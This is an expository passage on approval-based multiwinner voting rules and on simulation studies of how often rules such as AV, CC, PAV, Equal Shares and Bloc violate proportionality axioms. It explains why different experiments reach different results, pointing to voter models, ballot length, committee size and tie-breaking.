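On all three maps, AV, CC and Minimax are far apart. The proportional rules, including PAV, sequential PAV, sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares, form a cluster between AV and CC, far from Minimax. Sequential PAV guarantees none of the axioms the researchers tested, but it never violated one in these elections. The researchers also included rules with geometric weights, under which each additional approved member counts 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5 as much as the one before, depending on the rule. These rules lie near the cluster, but further from it the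 faster their weights fall.

The proportionality axioms alone do not explain why the proportional rules are so close together. *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* looked at real elections in which few committees satisfy JR or EJR+, and found that those few could still differ widely. The proportional rules could therefore choose very different committees, yet they choose similar ones. The same study found that these rules tend to elect candidates with many approvals over candidates who matter more for proportionality. This fits the finding by Faliszewski and colleagues that the cluster of proportional rules is often closer to AV than to CC.

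### Stable positions, changing distances

The cluster lies between AV and CC, and is closer to CC on the line than in the disjoint model. A likely reason is that a typical candidate on the line has about ten supporters, so ten winners receive about 100 approvals from 100 voters wherever they stand. PAV's score is then highest when each voter approves one winner, which is also what CC aims for. In the disjoint model, blocs vary in size by chance. If voters follow their central ballots exactly, PAV gives a bloc of 16 voters a second seat, worth 8 points, before it gives a bloc of seven its first, whereas CC always gives the smaller bloc its seat first.

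The opposite extreme is an electorate in which all voters approve the same ten candidates, as in the resampling model with φ = 0. AV and PAV both elect these ten, while CC needs only one of them to satisfy every voter and may fill the other nine seats with anyone. PAV's distance is then 0 from AV and up to 9 from CC, whereas in the ten-party election its distance was 8 from AV and 2 from CC. In both cases PAV is no further from AV than CC is, but the model determines which of the two PAV resembles more.

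The choice of model also affects how much two rules' committees differ. SAV, which splits each voter's point among the approved candidates, elects committees further from AV's on the line than in the disjoint model. In the disjoint model with little noise, nearly all ballots have ten approvals, so splitting the points barely changes the ranking of the candidates. On the line, the length of a ballot depends on how many candidates are near the voter. A candidate's supporters are close together, so their ballots tend to be similarly short or long, and the differences in ballot length do not average out.

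PAV and sequential PAV are almost indistinguishable on the Pabulib map, which suggests that sequential PAV, the faster rule, can replace PAV in such elections. This would save little time, because PAV is already fast on Pabulib ballots. The published maps do not include the models on which PAV is slow, such as p-IC and the disjoint model with two blocs.

How close Minimax appears to other rules depends on the method of comparison as well as the model. In the pictures by Godziszewski and colleagues, its winners often stood where those of CC or AV did, but on the maps it is far from both. Both findings can hold because Minimax scores a committee by its largest distance to any ballot. This is a whole number, so many very different committees can tie, and the tie-breaking method then picks one. Over thousands of elections, these choices may cover the same area as CC's winners without matching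 CC's committee in any one election.

Data from outside the experiment also support the general arrangement. In the Polkadot elections, the committees of sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares shared more members with each other than AV's committee shared with any other rule's. However, the distances can be much smaller when there are few seats and candidates. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) compared rules for ranked ballots and found that when committees differed, they often differed by a single member.

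*Drawing a Map of Elections* found that elections from the same model, or statistical culture, tend to be fairly similar, so each model's average represents its elections reasonably well. The paper recommends using as diverse a set of models as possible. Generating 10,000 elections instead of 1,000 from one model gives a more precise estimate of the average distance between two rules under that model, but does not show how far apart the rules would be under another.

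## How often rules break proportionality axioms under each model

For each of the 6,000 elections in their comparison, all with 100 voters and ten seats, Faliszewski and colleagues also checked whether each rule's committee satisfied JR, PJR, EJR and priceability. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of elections in which the committee satisfied JR, and the second is the percentage for EJR:

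| Rule | Resampling | Disjoint | Party-list | Line | Square | Pabulib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 100 / 100 | 63 / 63 | 8 / 8 | 1 / 1 | 12 / 12 | 98 / 98 |
| Minimax | 99 / 99 | 98 / 89 | 100 / 5 | 9 / 9 | 28 / 28 | 86 / 86 |
| CC | 100 / 61 | 100 / 85 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| Sequential CC | 100 / 100 | 100 / 88 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Greedy Monroe | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
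| Sequential PAV | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

PAV, sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares, like sequential PAV, produced no violations. The results for PJR and EJR were almost identical. The largest gap was for CC under resampling, where 65 percent of the committees satisfied PJR and 61 percent satisfied EJR.

### Approval Voting under six models

AV's results range from 1 to 100 percent, mostly because the models generate agreement among voters in different ways. Under resampling, each voter's ballot is a random variation on one central ballot of ten candidates, and AV elects those ten. At φ = 0.5, each of the ten gets about 55 approvals and every other candidate about five, and only one voter in 3,000 approves none of the ten. At φ = 1, the model becomes p-IC, where AV seldom leaves out a group that JR protects.

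In the disjoint and party-list models, AV can leave out entire blocs. This happens less often in the disjoint model, where φ can be large enough for voters to approve candidates outside their own bloc.

On the line, AV's winners cluster in a few stretches. They also cluster in the square, but AV breaks the axioms somewhat less often there, probably because fewer candidates have enough supporters to form a group entitled to representation. Candidates near the edges have far fewer supporters than those in the middle, so these groups of ten form mostly in the interior, where most of AV's winners are too.

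The 98 percent for Pabulib has a different cause. AV can violate JR only if a losing project has at least ten supporters among the 100 sampled voters. Each of the ten winners then has at least as many, so at least eleven projects must have ten or more supporters. That is rare when residents approve only a few of the 100 projects. If the average ballot contains five, for example, the average project has five supporters.

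AV's figures for JR and EJR are the same in every column. When AV failed an axiom, it almost always failed JR, the weakest one, by leaving a large group with no approved committee member.

### Records better and worse than the guarantees

Sequential PAV satisfied EJR in all 6,000 elections, although it guarantees neither EJR nor JR. Aziz and colleagues constructed an election in which it fails JR, but their example needs a block of voters of almost exactly the right size, which random ballots seldom produce. Sequential Phragmén, which guarantees only PJR, also satisfied EJR in every election. PAV and sequential PAV always chose priceable committees, although neither rule guarantees priceability.

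Boehmer and colleagues found that about a third of the committees sequential PAV chose on Polkadot were not priceable, a weakness the simulations did not show. Six thousand successes under six models therefore don't rule out frequent failures in another electorate.

CC guarantees JR and nothing stronger. It satisfied EJR in 98 percent of the elections on the line, where AV did so in 1 percent, but in only 61 percent of the resampling elections, where AV always did. CC can fail EJR in the resampling elections because giving a voter a second approved member adds nothing to a committee's CC score. At φ = 0.2, each central candidate has about 82 supporters, so two or three members are enough to reach almost everyone, and CC may then give the remaining seats to candidates with hardly any support. But about 45 voters approve any given four of the central candidates. These voters form a 4-cohesive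 group, so EJR requires that at least one of them approve four committee members. Sequential CC, a fast approximation, satisfied EJR in every resampling election. The difference probably comes from how the two programs fill seats that add no coverage.

In party-list elections, CC gives each party one seat, which violates PJR and EJR when a party has at least 20 voters, as happened in 96 percent of the elections. Rules with geometric weights have the same problem to a lesser extent. If each further member counts half as much as the one before, the fourth seat of a party with 40 voters adds 40/8 = 5 points, less than the first seat of a party with six voters. This rule satisfied EJR in 55 percent of the party-list elections, compared with 20 percent when each further member counts a fifth as much as the one before.

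Minimax satisfied justified representation (JR) in every party-list election but in only 9 percent of elections on the line. Every party-list ballot approves ten candidates, so Minimax gives each party a seat. On the line, ballot lengths vary by chance, and Minimax favors voters with long ballots over groups with short ones.

Greedy Monroe fills the seats one at a time. Each new member represents at most n/k voters, here ten, and the rule chooses the candidate who can represent the most voters that have no representative yet. Its committees satisfied EJR in all 6,000 elections, although the rule does not guarantee this, but only 29 percent of its committees in the party-list elections were priceable. The ten parties from the section on blocs, with 19, 14, 13, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 4 voters, show how priceability can fail. Greedy Monroe gives the largest party two seats and each of the next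 eight parties one. For the party with five voters to pay for its seat, every voter needs a budget of at least 1/5. The party with 14 voters would then have 2.8, spend 1 and keep 1.8, but the supporters of a losing candidate may together keep no more than 1. PAV gives that party a second seat instead, and its committee is priceable with a budget of 0.15. Both committees satisfy EJR, which entitles 14 voters to only one seat.

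### Whether the elections tested the axioms

A rule that never violates an axiom in simulations may represent groups well, or the elections may have contained no group it could have left out. If an election has no group that deserves two or more seats, JR, PJR and EJR impose the same requirement. Faliszewski and colleagues found such groups, called 2-cohesive, in 717 of the 1,000 resampling elections and 311 of the 1,000 disjoint elections.

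A 2-cohesive group needs 20 voters who approve the same two candidates. Under resampling, about 30 voters approve any given two of the central candidates at φ = 0.5, but only about eight do at φ = 0.8. Such groups should therefore disappear somewhere around φ = 0.7, which fits the figure of 717 because φ ran evenly from 0 to 1. All of these groups want the same ten candidates, and AV elects those ten. The resampling elections can therefore test whether CC gives the majority too few seats, but not whether a rule ignores minorities.

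The 311 is harder to explain. With the published parameters, each of the ten blocs has ten voters on average, and a 2-cohesive group needs about 20 voters from a single bloc. If every voter picks a bloc uniformly at random, some bloc reaches that size in only about 2 percent of elections. The blocs in the experiment were probably more unequal than the description implies. CC always satisfies JR, so it can fail EJR only when some group deserves at least two seats. It failed EJR in 15 percent of the disjoint elections, so at least that share contained such a group. New elections generated from the published description may therefore not reproduce AV's 63 percent.

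By the same reasoning, CC's EJR failure rate under each of the other models is a lower bound on the share of elections containing a group with a claim to several seats. CC failed EJR in 96 percent of the party-list elections, 2 percent of the elections on the line and in the square, and practically none of the Pabulib elections. The true shares may be higher because CC can satisfy EJR by luck. But on the line a candidate has about ten supporters, half of what a 2-cohesive group needs, so EJR can add little to JR, and the perfect EJR records on the line are in effect JR records.

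### How a random committee does

A rule's record of satisfying proportionality axioms means more if most other committees would have failed them. In *An Experimental View on Committees Providing Justified Representation*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2019) tested how often random committees satisfy JR, PJR and EJR. They used 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats, and drew elections from p-IC, points on a line and points in a square. For each model, they tried many values of p or the radius, giving from about one to about 40 approvals per ballot. They generated 500 elections per value and tested one randomly chosen committee in each.

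Under p-IC, the chance that a random committee satisfied JR never fell below 80 percent, and every committee that satisfied JR also satisfied EJR. The lowest observed rates were much lower under the spatial models, at 14.2 percent on the line and 19.8 percent in the square. Random committees did worst when voters approved about ten of the 100 candidates. The average candidate then has ten supporters, just enough to claim a representative, and a random committee still leaves many voters without an approved member. With fewer approvals, hardly any candidate reaches that threshold, and with many more, almost everyone approves someone on the committee. With twice as many candidates, the worst point moved to about 20 approvals, the same share of the candidates.

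In the spatial models, every committee that satisfied JR also satisfied PJR and EJR when voters approved up to about ten candidates each. The axioms differed most at 23 to 26 approvals per ballot, when each candidate has enough supporters for two seats, and mainly in the model that places voters and candidates on a line. Even there, more than half of the committees that satisfied JR also satisfied EJR.

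These rates help to interpret the 2023 table, because the radii of 0.05 on the line and 0.2 in the square are among those that Bredereck and colleagues tried. Random committees satisfied JR at least 14 percent of the time on the line and at least 20 percent in the square, compared with 1 and 12 percent for AV. AV does worse than chance on these ballots because it concentrates the seats, while random selection spreads them out. PAV's 100 percent on the line is evidence in its favor, because up to 86 percent of random committees would have failed. Under p-IC, a rule could only improve on a baseline of 80 percent.

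Under the resampling model, how often a random committee satisfies a proportionality axiom depends on the axiom. If φ is 0, all voters approve the same ten of the 100 candidates. A random committee of ten then satisfies JR about two thirds of the time, since it needs to include only one of those candidates. EJR requires all ten, and the probability that a random committee includes them is about 1 in 17 trillion. AV always selects those ten because they have the most approvals.

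### Why one or two members can be enough

To explain why so many committees satisfy JR, Bredereck and colleagues examined how few candidates can satisfy the axiom by themselves. If a small set does, the other seats can go to anyone. In elections where voters approved about ten candidates and committees had two to 15 seats, the smallest such set typically filled fewer than half of the seats.

A rough calculation for the line gives a similar figure. With a radius of 0.06, each member represents the voters on 12 percent of the line, so four well-placed members represent 48 percent. JR allows each of the five gaps between and beside them to hold just under 10 percent of the voters, which accounts for almost all of the rest. Four of the ten members can therefore nearly satisfy JR, although about half of the voters approve none of the four.

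In an example from Chingoma and colleagues, 24 voters elect four committee members, so JR protects groups of six. The voters form four groups of six, each with its own candidate, and one voter in each group also approves a fifth candidate, e. Any committee that includes e satisfies JR, because each group then has at most five voters without an approved member. The other three members could be candidates nobody approves, leaving 20 of the 24 voters without a member they approve.

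JR also rarely excludes a particular candidate. Bredereck and colleagues proved that any candidate with at least one supporter belongs to some committee that satisfies JR, and that the same holds for PJR and EJR. In their simulations, the committees that satisfied JR varied widely in how many voters approved at least one member and in how many members the average voter approved. AV, CC, PAV and sequential Phragmén elected committees close to the best possible combinations of these two measures, while random committees that satisfied JR were some way below. A low rate of JR violations is therefore weak evidence that a rule elects good committees, even where JR excludes many other committees.

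The researchers called for a convincing model in which JR, PJR and EJR differ substantially. They had also tried the urn model, other distributions of points and real elections from PrefLib, with similar results. The party-list model partly meets this request, since CC satisfied JR in every election the model generated but EJR in only 4 percent. But the model assumes that every voter is completely loyal to one party, which is hardly more realistic than the independent voters of p-IC.

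### A stricter axiom

Another way to make the test harder is to keep the same model and use a stronger axiom, such as EJR+. Suppose two voters elect a two-member committee. One approves a and b, and the other approves a and c. The committee {b, c} satisfies EJR because the voters agree on only one candidate, so they are not a 2-cohesive group. It violates EJR+ because the voters together deserve two seats, both approve the unelected candidate a, and each approves only one committee member.

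*Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) introduced EJR+ and tested random committees on synthetic elections with 100 voters, 50 candidates and ten seats. Far fewer committees satisfied EJR+ than EJR, and nearly as many satisfied PJR+ as PJR. Still, more than half of the random committees satisfied EJR+ for a large share of the parameter values tested.

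EJR+ is also much faster to check than PJR or EJR. A program only has to count, for each losing candidate, the supporters who approve too few committee members. Checking PJR or EJR can take impractically long in the worst case, and Bredereck and colleagues had to solve an optimization problem for every committee. A fast test lets experimenters examine thousands of committees in elections with tens of thousands of voters.

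### Real budgeting elections with more seats

*Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* estimated what share of all possible committees satisfy JR and what share satisfy EJR+ in 369 Pabulib elections, by drawing committees at random until 5,000 had passed. The elections were all those on Pabulib with approval ballots and an average of at least four approvals. They had 7 to 138 projects and 69 to 95,899 voters, and the study included every voter and project.

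The study set the number of seats at half the number of projects. The 2023 comparison used ten seats for 100 projects, so a group needed 10 percent of the voters to have a claim. With 50 seats, a group would need only 2 percent, so many more projects have enough support. The researchers chose one half because it gave the most elections in which EJR+ excluded more than 5 percent of committees. They report a similar general pattern for smaller committees, down to a tenth of the number of projects, and for sizes derived from the city's budget.

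In many elections almost any committee satisfied the axioms, consistent with the earlier impression. But of the 360 elections for which the estimates finished in time, 56 had at most 5 percent of committees satisfying EJR+, and 24 had at most 25 percent satisfying JR. In one Amsterdam election with 40 projects, only 0.2 percent of committees satisfied EJR+, and all such committees in the sample included the same eight projects. In 275 of the 369 elections, some committee satisfied JR but not EJR+. In 70, exactly the same committees satisfied both axioms, and the program did not determine whether this was true of the other 24.

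These results contradict a remark in the Polkadot study that proportionality axioms "seem to lose their discriminative power in practice". This is partly because the two papers address different questions. In the Polkadot study, Boehmer and colleagues were trying to tell proportional rules apart, and in their data four rules all satisfied EJR+ every day. The newer study counts all committees, including those no sensible rule would elect. An axiom can exclude 95 percent of committees and still not distinguish PAV from Equal Shares, because both always satisfy it.

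The share of committees that pass also changes abruptly with the number of seats. Adding seats lowers n/k, the number of unrepresented supporters a project needs to cause a violation. More projects then have enough supporters, and those that already did need fewer of them to be unrepresented. If 20 percent of voters approve a project, then with five seats JR is violated only if all of them are unrepresented, but with 20 seats a quarter is enough. However, a larger committee also leaves fewer voters unrepresented. In the 2022 election in Warsaw's Praga-Północ district, JR was easy to satisfy with 20 to 60 seats and restrictive below and above that range. In the same district's 2017 election, the share jumped at 19 seats, when one more project passed the threshold. An experiment with a single committee size can therefore report a high or a low violation rate for the same ballots.

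### Where the synthetic elections differ

The same study generated elections with 150 voters, 50 candidates and ten seats. It used the resampling model with φ from 0.6 to 0.9, and uniform points on a line or in a square with radii from 0.04 to 0.32. The researchers kept only parameter values at which the axioms tended to exclude some committees. The shares of easy and hard elections therefore cannot be compared with those in the real data, though the structure of the elections can.

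Each kind of synthetic election was more uniform than the real ones. As the number of seats varied, the share of committees that pass stayed fairly flat in most resampling elections. In some elections from the spatial model, the share jumped suddenly at committee sizes where another candidate gained enough supporters for a claim. The curves for the real elections, from Pabulib, came in many shapes, with several peaks and drops that this threshold only partly explains.

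The most useful difference concerns the candidates who matter for proportionality. The researchers measured a candidate's importance by the share of satisfactory committees that include them, and calculated how closely this followed the candidate's number of approvals. The table shows the average correlation within an election, for elections in which EJR+ excluded at least 5 percent of committees:

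| Data | Committees that satisfy JR | Committees that satisfy EJR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Pabulib | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Spatial | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Under resampling, candidates differ only in whether they are on the central ballot. The popular candidates are also those a proportional committee needs, so a rule that counts approvals does well. In spatial elections, a candidate with few approvals may be the only one near an isolated group. AV's scores of 100 percent under resampling and 1 percent on the line reflect this difference. Pabulib falls between the two models, closer to the spatial one. In the 2017 election in Warsaw's Wysokie-Okęcie area, the most and least popular projects appeared in satisfactory committees about equally often, while a project with a middling number of approvals appeared in all of them.

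This makes AV's 98 percent on Pabulib less reassuring. The high rate comes from elections with ten seats for 100 projects, in which few groups reach the threshold. The newer study did not test AV, but its data shows that with more seats, some cities' ballots contain claims to representation that approval counts do not reveal. AV's low violation rate on Pabulib is therefore better explained by a shortage of groups to leave out. PAV, Equal Shares and sequential Phragmén have perfect scores on the line and in party-list elections, where AV fails almost every time. The lottery also usually fails on the line. For these three rules, the results support the other explanation, that the rules themselves prevent violations.

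### Entitlement at a smaller quota

The rate of violations also depends on how many voters a seat requires. The axioms so far use the Hare quota, n/k. STV elections usually use the Droop quota, for which more than n/(k + 1) voters are enough. With one seat, JR protects only a group of all voters under the Hare quota, but any majority under the Droop quota. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, defined Droop versions of JR, EJR+ and other axioms, proved that each can always be satisfied, and measured how much harder they are to satisfy.

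One experiment used elections drawn from the resampling, noise and truncated urn models, each with 500 voters, 50 candidates and ten seats. With these numbers, a group needs 50 voters to claim its first seat under the Hare quota and 46 under the Droop quota. The parameter p was set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, with 100 values of φ or α for each and 400 elections per combination. Random committees usually satisfied JR under both quotas. They satisfied EJR+ far less often, and its Droop version least often, especially at p = 0.8.

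A second experiment replaced the random committees with those chosen by Equal Shares, which always satisfies the usual JR and EJR+. Equal Shares rarely violated the Droop version of JR. But over large ranges of the parameters it seldom or never satisfied the Droop version of EJR+, most clearly under the resampling and urn models at p = 0.8. This is probably because the gap between the usual and Droop quotas grows with the size of the group, from about five voters for a group entitled to one seat to about 45 for a group entitled to ten.

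Suppose 490 of 500 voters approve the same ten candidates for a ten-seat committee, and the other ten voters approve nobody. Equal Shares gives each voter a budget of 10/500, and each seat costs 1. The 490 voters have 9.8 together, so they buy nine seats and cannot afford the tenth, which the standard version of the rule leaves empty. Under the Hare quota, a group needs all 500 voters to claim ten seats, so the committee satisfies EJR+. Under the Droop quota, 455 voters are enough, so the committee fails EJR+. Casey and Elkind show that a slightly larger starting budget removes the problem.

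In a third experiment, with p-IC ballots, 100 voters and one to nine seats, the two versions of EJR+ differed clearly for some values of p, even at the larger committee sizes. The researchers stopped at nine seats because the quotas are nearly the same from ten seats on. With 100 voters and ten seats, as in the 2023 comparison, the first seat requires ten voters under either quota, so using the Droop version of JR would not have changed any rule's score in the table.

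## Why experiments on the same rules disagree

In the experiment by Faliszewski and colleagues, AV broke JR in 92 percent of the party-list elections and 99 percent of the elections on a line. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2026), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, tested the same rule under its other name, Bloc, and it broke JR in fewer than one election in 2,000. Both teams used well-known models and the same definition of JR. The gap comes mostly from ballot length, the number of candidates, what the averages cover and how the program breaks ties, which are details that take up a line or two in a paper.

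### Seventeen distributions and thirteen axioms

Caiata and colleagues generated elections with 50 voters and five, six or seven candidates, and tried every committee size from one seat to one fewer than the number of candidates. Each voter ranks all the candidates. For rules that need approval ballots, each voter approves as many of their top-ranked candidates as there are seats, so the number of approvals per voter ranges from one to six.

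The rankings come from 16 distributions. Eight are Euclidean models in three or ten dimensions. The others are IC, IAC, the normalized Mallows model, the urn model, Conitzer's and Walsh's single-peaked models, a model in which all voters share one ranking, and stratification, in which all voters put the same half of the candidates on top and order each half at random. A seventeenth distribution mixes these 16 in equal parts. For each combination of distribution, number of candidates and number of seats, the researchers tested the rules on 25,000 profiles, where a profile is the full list of voters' rankings in one election.

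Seven of the 13 axioms concern majorities or unanimous voters. The most demanding is the Condorcet axiom, which requires the rule to elect a committee if each of its members beats every outsider in a majority vote. The other six concern groups of voters. JR, EJR and the core use the approval ballots, and the remaining three use the rankings. Dummett's condition requires that if at least ℓ·n/k voters rank the same ℓ candidates on top, in any order, all ℓ win. The solid coalitions axiom requires this only for a single candidate whom n/k voters rank first. Local stability fails if n/k voters all prefer the same losing candidate to every committee member.

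The axiom violation rate of a rule is

(1 / (number of axioms × number of profiles)) × Σ v(A, P),

where the sum runs over every axiom A and every profile P, and v(A, P) is 1 if the rule's committee breaks A in P and 0 otherwise. A rule that always breaks one axiom and never breaks the other twelve has a rate of 7.7 percent. So does a rule that breaks all 13 axioms in one profile out of 13.

These are the percentages for seven candidates, averaged over all distributions and numbers of seats:

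| Rule | All 13 axioms | JR | Condorcet | Dummett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 2.1 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 4.4 |
| Bloc | 3.9 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 8.0 |
| PAV | 4.3 | 0 | 30.8 | 8.8 |
| STV | 4.8 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0 |
| Equal Shares | 4.9 | 0 | 35.1 | 9.6 |
| SNTV | 9.9 | 0.1 | 61.9 | 6.2 |
| One random voter's ballot | 10.5 | 3.0 | 59.4 | 14.8 |
| Minimax | 15.7 | 1.5 | 75.0 | 21.9 |
| CC | 19.5 | 0 | 75.6 | 30.8 |
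| Random committee | 23.7 | 4.9 | 84.5 | 32.6 |
| Committee that breaks the most axioms | 44.0 | 23.4 | 91.9 | 55.5 |

An entry of 0.0 means a few violations, rounded to zero. The best rules were k-Borda and Bloc, which select individually popular candidates. The researchers concluded that such candidates also tend to form proportional committees. Electing the k names on one random voter's ballot did better than Minimax or CC.

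How often rules violated axioms depended on the distribution. Under IC and IAC, even the committee that violated the most axioms violated relatively few, because all candidates have similar support and any committee is about as good as another. Most rules violated axioms more often on identical, single-peaked and stratified rankings, where voters agree on more and a committee can therefore violate more axioms. Results could also differ between distributions with a similar amount of structure. Many rules often violated local stability under Conitzer's single-peaked model but not under Walsh's, which concentrates voters around the middle candidates.

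The researchers also measured how much the rules' committees overlap. They divided the number of members on which two committees differ by the largest possible number, which is the smaller of the committee size and the number of candidates left out. Identical committees are at distance 0, and with seven candidates two random committees are 0.71 apart on average. Bloc and PAV were 0.07 apart, Bloc and k-Borda 0.25, and Bloc and STV 0.36. Minimax and sequential CC were 0.81 apart, farther than random committees are on average.

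### Ballots as long as the committee

Bloc's record on JR follows largely from the ballot format. If a voter approves exactly k of m candidates, the voter rejects the other m − k. At most m − k committee members can be among them, so the committee has at least

k − (m − k) = 2k − m

members whom the voter approves. When 2k is greater than m, every voter approves at least one member of every possible committee, and JR cannot fail under any model. With seven candidates, this is the case for four, five and six seats. Caiata and colleagues mention the effect for identical rankings, but it holds for all rankings.

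Bloc can hardly violate JR with one or two seats either. With one seat, JR applies only if all 50 voters approve the same candidate, and Bloc always elects such a candidate. With two seats, a violation requires 25 voters who approve some losing candidate and neither winner. The losing candidate then has at least 25 approvals, and each winner has at most 25, because only the other 25 voters can approve a winner. Bloc therefore violates JR only if all three candidates have exactly 25 approvals and the tie is broken against the losing candidate.

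For seven candidates, only three seats remain:

| Seats | Voters needed for a JR claim | Fewest approved members any voter can have | Share of possible ballots with nobody on a given committee | Can Bloc break JR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 86% | No |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 48% | Only in an exact tie |
| 3 | 17 | 0 | 11% | Yes |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 0% | No |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 0% | No |
| 6 | 9 | 5 | 0% | No |

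Even with three seats, Bloc violates JR only in unusual electorates. For example, if 33 voters approve {a, b, c} and 17 approve {d, e, f}, Bloc elects a, b and c, which violates JR. A violation requires at least 17 voters who share a choice and whose three choices are all among the four losing candidates. With six candidates, three is again the only number of seats that allows a violation without a tie, and with five candidates no number does.

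This also explains the low figure in the last row of the first table. For each profile, the researchers searched all committees for the one that violated the most axioms. Even that committee violated JR in only 23 percent of profiles, although a different committee might have violated it somewhat more often. All of these violations must come from elections with one, two or three seats, so the rate in those elections averages 47 percent.

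The same guarantee makes EJR easier to satisfy. With six seats, every voter approves at least five members, so EJR can fail only if all 50 voters approve the same six candidates and one of the six loses. Bloc would elect all six in that case, so its low violation rates for JR and EJR are poor evidence that individually popular candidates represent minorities.

But long ballots relative to the number of seats are not enough to protect AV. In the party-list elections of Faliszewski and colleagues, every voter also approves exactly as many candidates as there are seats, but there are ten seats and 100 candidates, so 2k − m is −80 and gives no guarantee.

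### Seven candidates or a hundred

A short list of candidates limits how many separate groups an electorate can split into. With seven candidates and three seats, at most two groups of voters can have ballots with no candidates in common, so the Bloc rule can shut out at most one of them, and only if that group has 17 to 25 of the 50 voters. With 100 candidates and ten seats, ten groups can support entirely different candidates, and AV can shut out nine of them.

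Even with the same model, the number of candidates matters a lot, as Conitzer's single-peaked model shows. With three seats and seven candidates, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, each voter approves three neighboring candidates. On average, 57 percent of voters approve candidate 3, and the same share approve candidate 5. The share is 43 percent for each of candidates 2, 4 and 6, and 29 percent for each of candidates 1 and 7. Bloc therefore nearly always elects 3 and 5. When it does, every voter has an approved member, because any three neighboring candidates include 3 or 5. With 100 candidates and ten seats, Bloc may elect ten neighboring candidates and leave about four fifths of voters without an approved member.

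The rules themselves also become more alike. With seven candidates and six seats, Bloc drops the candidate with the fewest approvals. PAV does the same, because each voter who approves the dropped candidate has five approved members instead of six, which lowers the score by 1/6. With five seats, every voter has at least three approved members, so only the weights for a fourth and fifth member, 1/4 and 1/5, can affect the outcome. These are nearly equal, and AV weights all members equally. With one seat, the two rules are identical. This similarity is probably the main reason the distance between Bloc and PAV is only 0.07. In the ten-party example with 100 candidates, however, AV and PAV differ on eight of the ten seats.

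Experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two designs about whether PAV is worth its extra computing time, and both conclusions could be right for different elections. A club that elects four of its seven candidates gains little from PAV over Bloc if members must approve four names each, but a city that picks ten of 100 projects may gain a lot.

### What an average combines

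The figures in the first table average over numbers of seats, distributions and axioms, and each of these averages affects how the rules compare.

Averaging over committee sizes mixes elections in which JR can fail with elections in which it cannot. At three of the six sizes, every rule has a JR violation rate of zero, and so does a random committee. A random committee violates JR 9.8 percent of the time with one to three seats, so its average over all six sizes is 4.9 percent.

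Half of the 16 basic distributions are Euclidean models in three or ten dimensions, so they get half the weight in an average over distributions. None of the 16 is a one-dimensional or party-list model. Adding more models on which AV fails would raise its average failure rate without any change in the rule. AV's average JR failure rate over the six models of Faliszewski and colleagues is 53 percent, which is not close to its rate on any of the six.

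The average over axioms depends heavily on the Condorcet axiom, which accounts for about half of Bloc's violations and 70 percent of STV's. Without it, the mean violation rate over the other twelve axioms is 1.3 percent for k-Borda, 1.6 percent for STV and 2.1 percent for Bloc, so STV's rate falls below Bloc's. Overlap between axioms also affects the average. Since the core implies EJR and EJR implies JR, a committee that breaks JR breaks all three and adds three violations to the count. Caiata and colleagues identified six axioms from which they could derive the others, in some cases only under extra conditions, and used that shorter list for some of their tests.

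Several axioms also depend on information that some of the rules don't use. Dummett's condition, solid coalitions and local stability refer to rankings, but PAV and Equal Shares use only each voter's top k candidates. With three seats, the solid coalitions axiom entitles 17 voters who rank the same candidate first to that candidate, but approval ballots don't distinguish them from 17 voters who rank the candidate third. Part of k-Borda's lead over PAV therefore comes from using rankings instead of approvals.

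A rule tuned to reduce average violations across a mixture of voter models also depends on that mixture. Caiata and colleagues started with the Borda points and used an optimization program to adjust them to reduce violations on 2,000 profiles from the mixed distribution. On fresh profiles from the same mixture, the new points lowered the violation rate from 3.4 to 2.8 percent with five seats but made no visible difference with two. The new points usually drop sharply after the first k positions. A mixture with fewer Euclidean profiles might favor other points.

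### Ties and the order of the names

The 2k − m argument also implies that if 2k is greater than m, every committee gets the highest possible CC score, so all committees tie. The researchers broke ties by the order of the candidates' names, so with seven candidates and four or more seats, CC elects the same names in every profile. Because they shuffled the names beforehand, this is equivalent to picking a committee at random.

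One variant of CC also elects a committee with the highest possible CC score, but breaks ties in favor of the committee that gives the most voters a second approved member, then a third, and so on. Its mean violation rate was 6.1 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for CC. The difference comes entirely from the choice among tied committees. Ties probably also explain why CC and sequential CC were 0.67 apart, which the researchers found odd for two rules with such similar definitions.

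Minimax, which often produces ties anyway, has the same weakness. If every voter approves k candidates, a committee's score depends only on the voter who approves the fewest of its members, so many committees tie for the best score.

When all voters have the same ranking, SNTV gives one seat to their common favorite, and the other candidates tie with no first places. With seven candidates and four seats, 20 committees tie, and only one of them consists of the voters' four favorites. If the names are in random order, SNTV misses the unanimous choice in about three quarters of such profiles, averaged over the numbers of seats. Identical rankings are one of the 16 basic distributions, so SNTV should violate the axiom that requires electing the voters' unanimous top k in about 4.7 percent of all profiles. The observed rate was 4.9 percent, so nearly all of these violations reflect how the program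 chose between candidates without votes.

Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023), in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, found that ties are also quite frequent in moderately sized elections from the resampling model, a line with candidate radii, and Pabulib. Ties under AV are easy to count. If s candidates are certain of a seat and t candidates tie for the remaining k − s seats, the number of winning committees is the number of ways to choose k − s of the t candidates. For example, five candidates tied for the last two seats produce ten winning committees.

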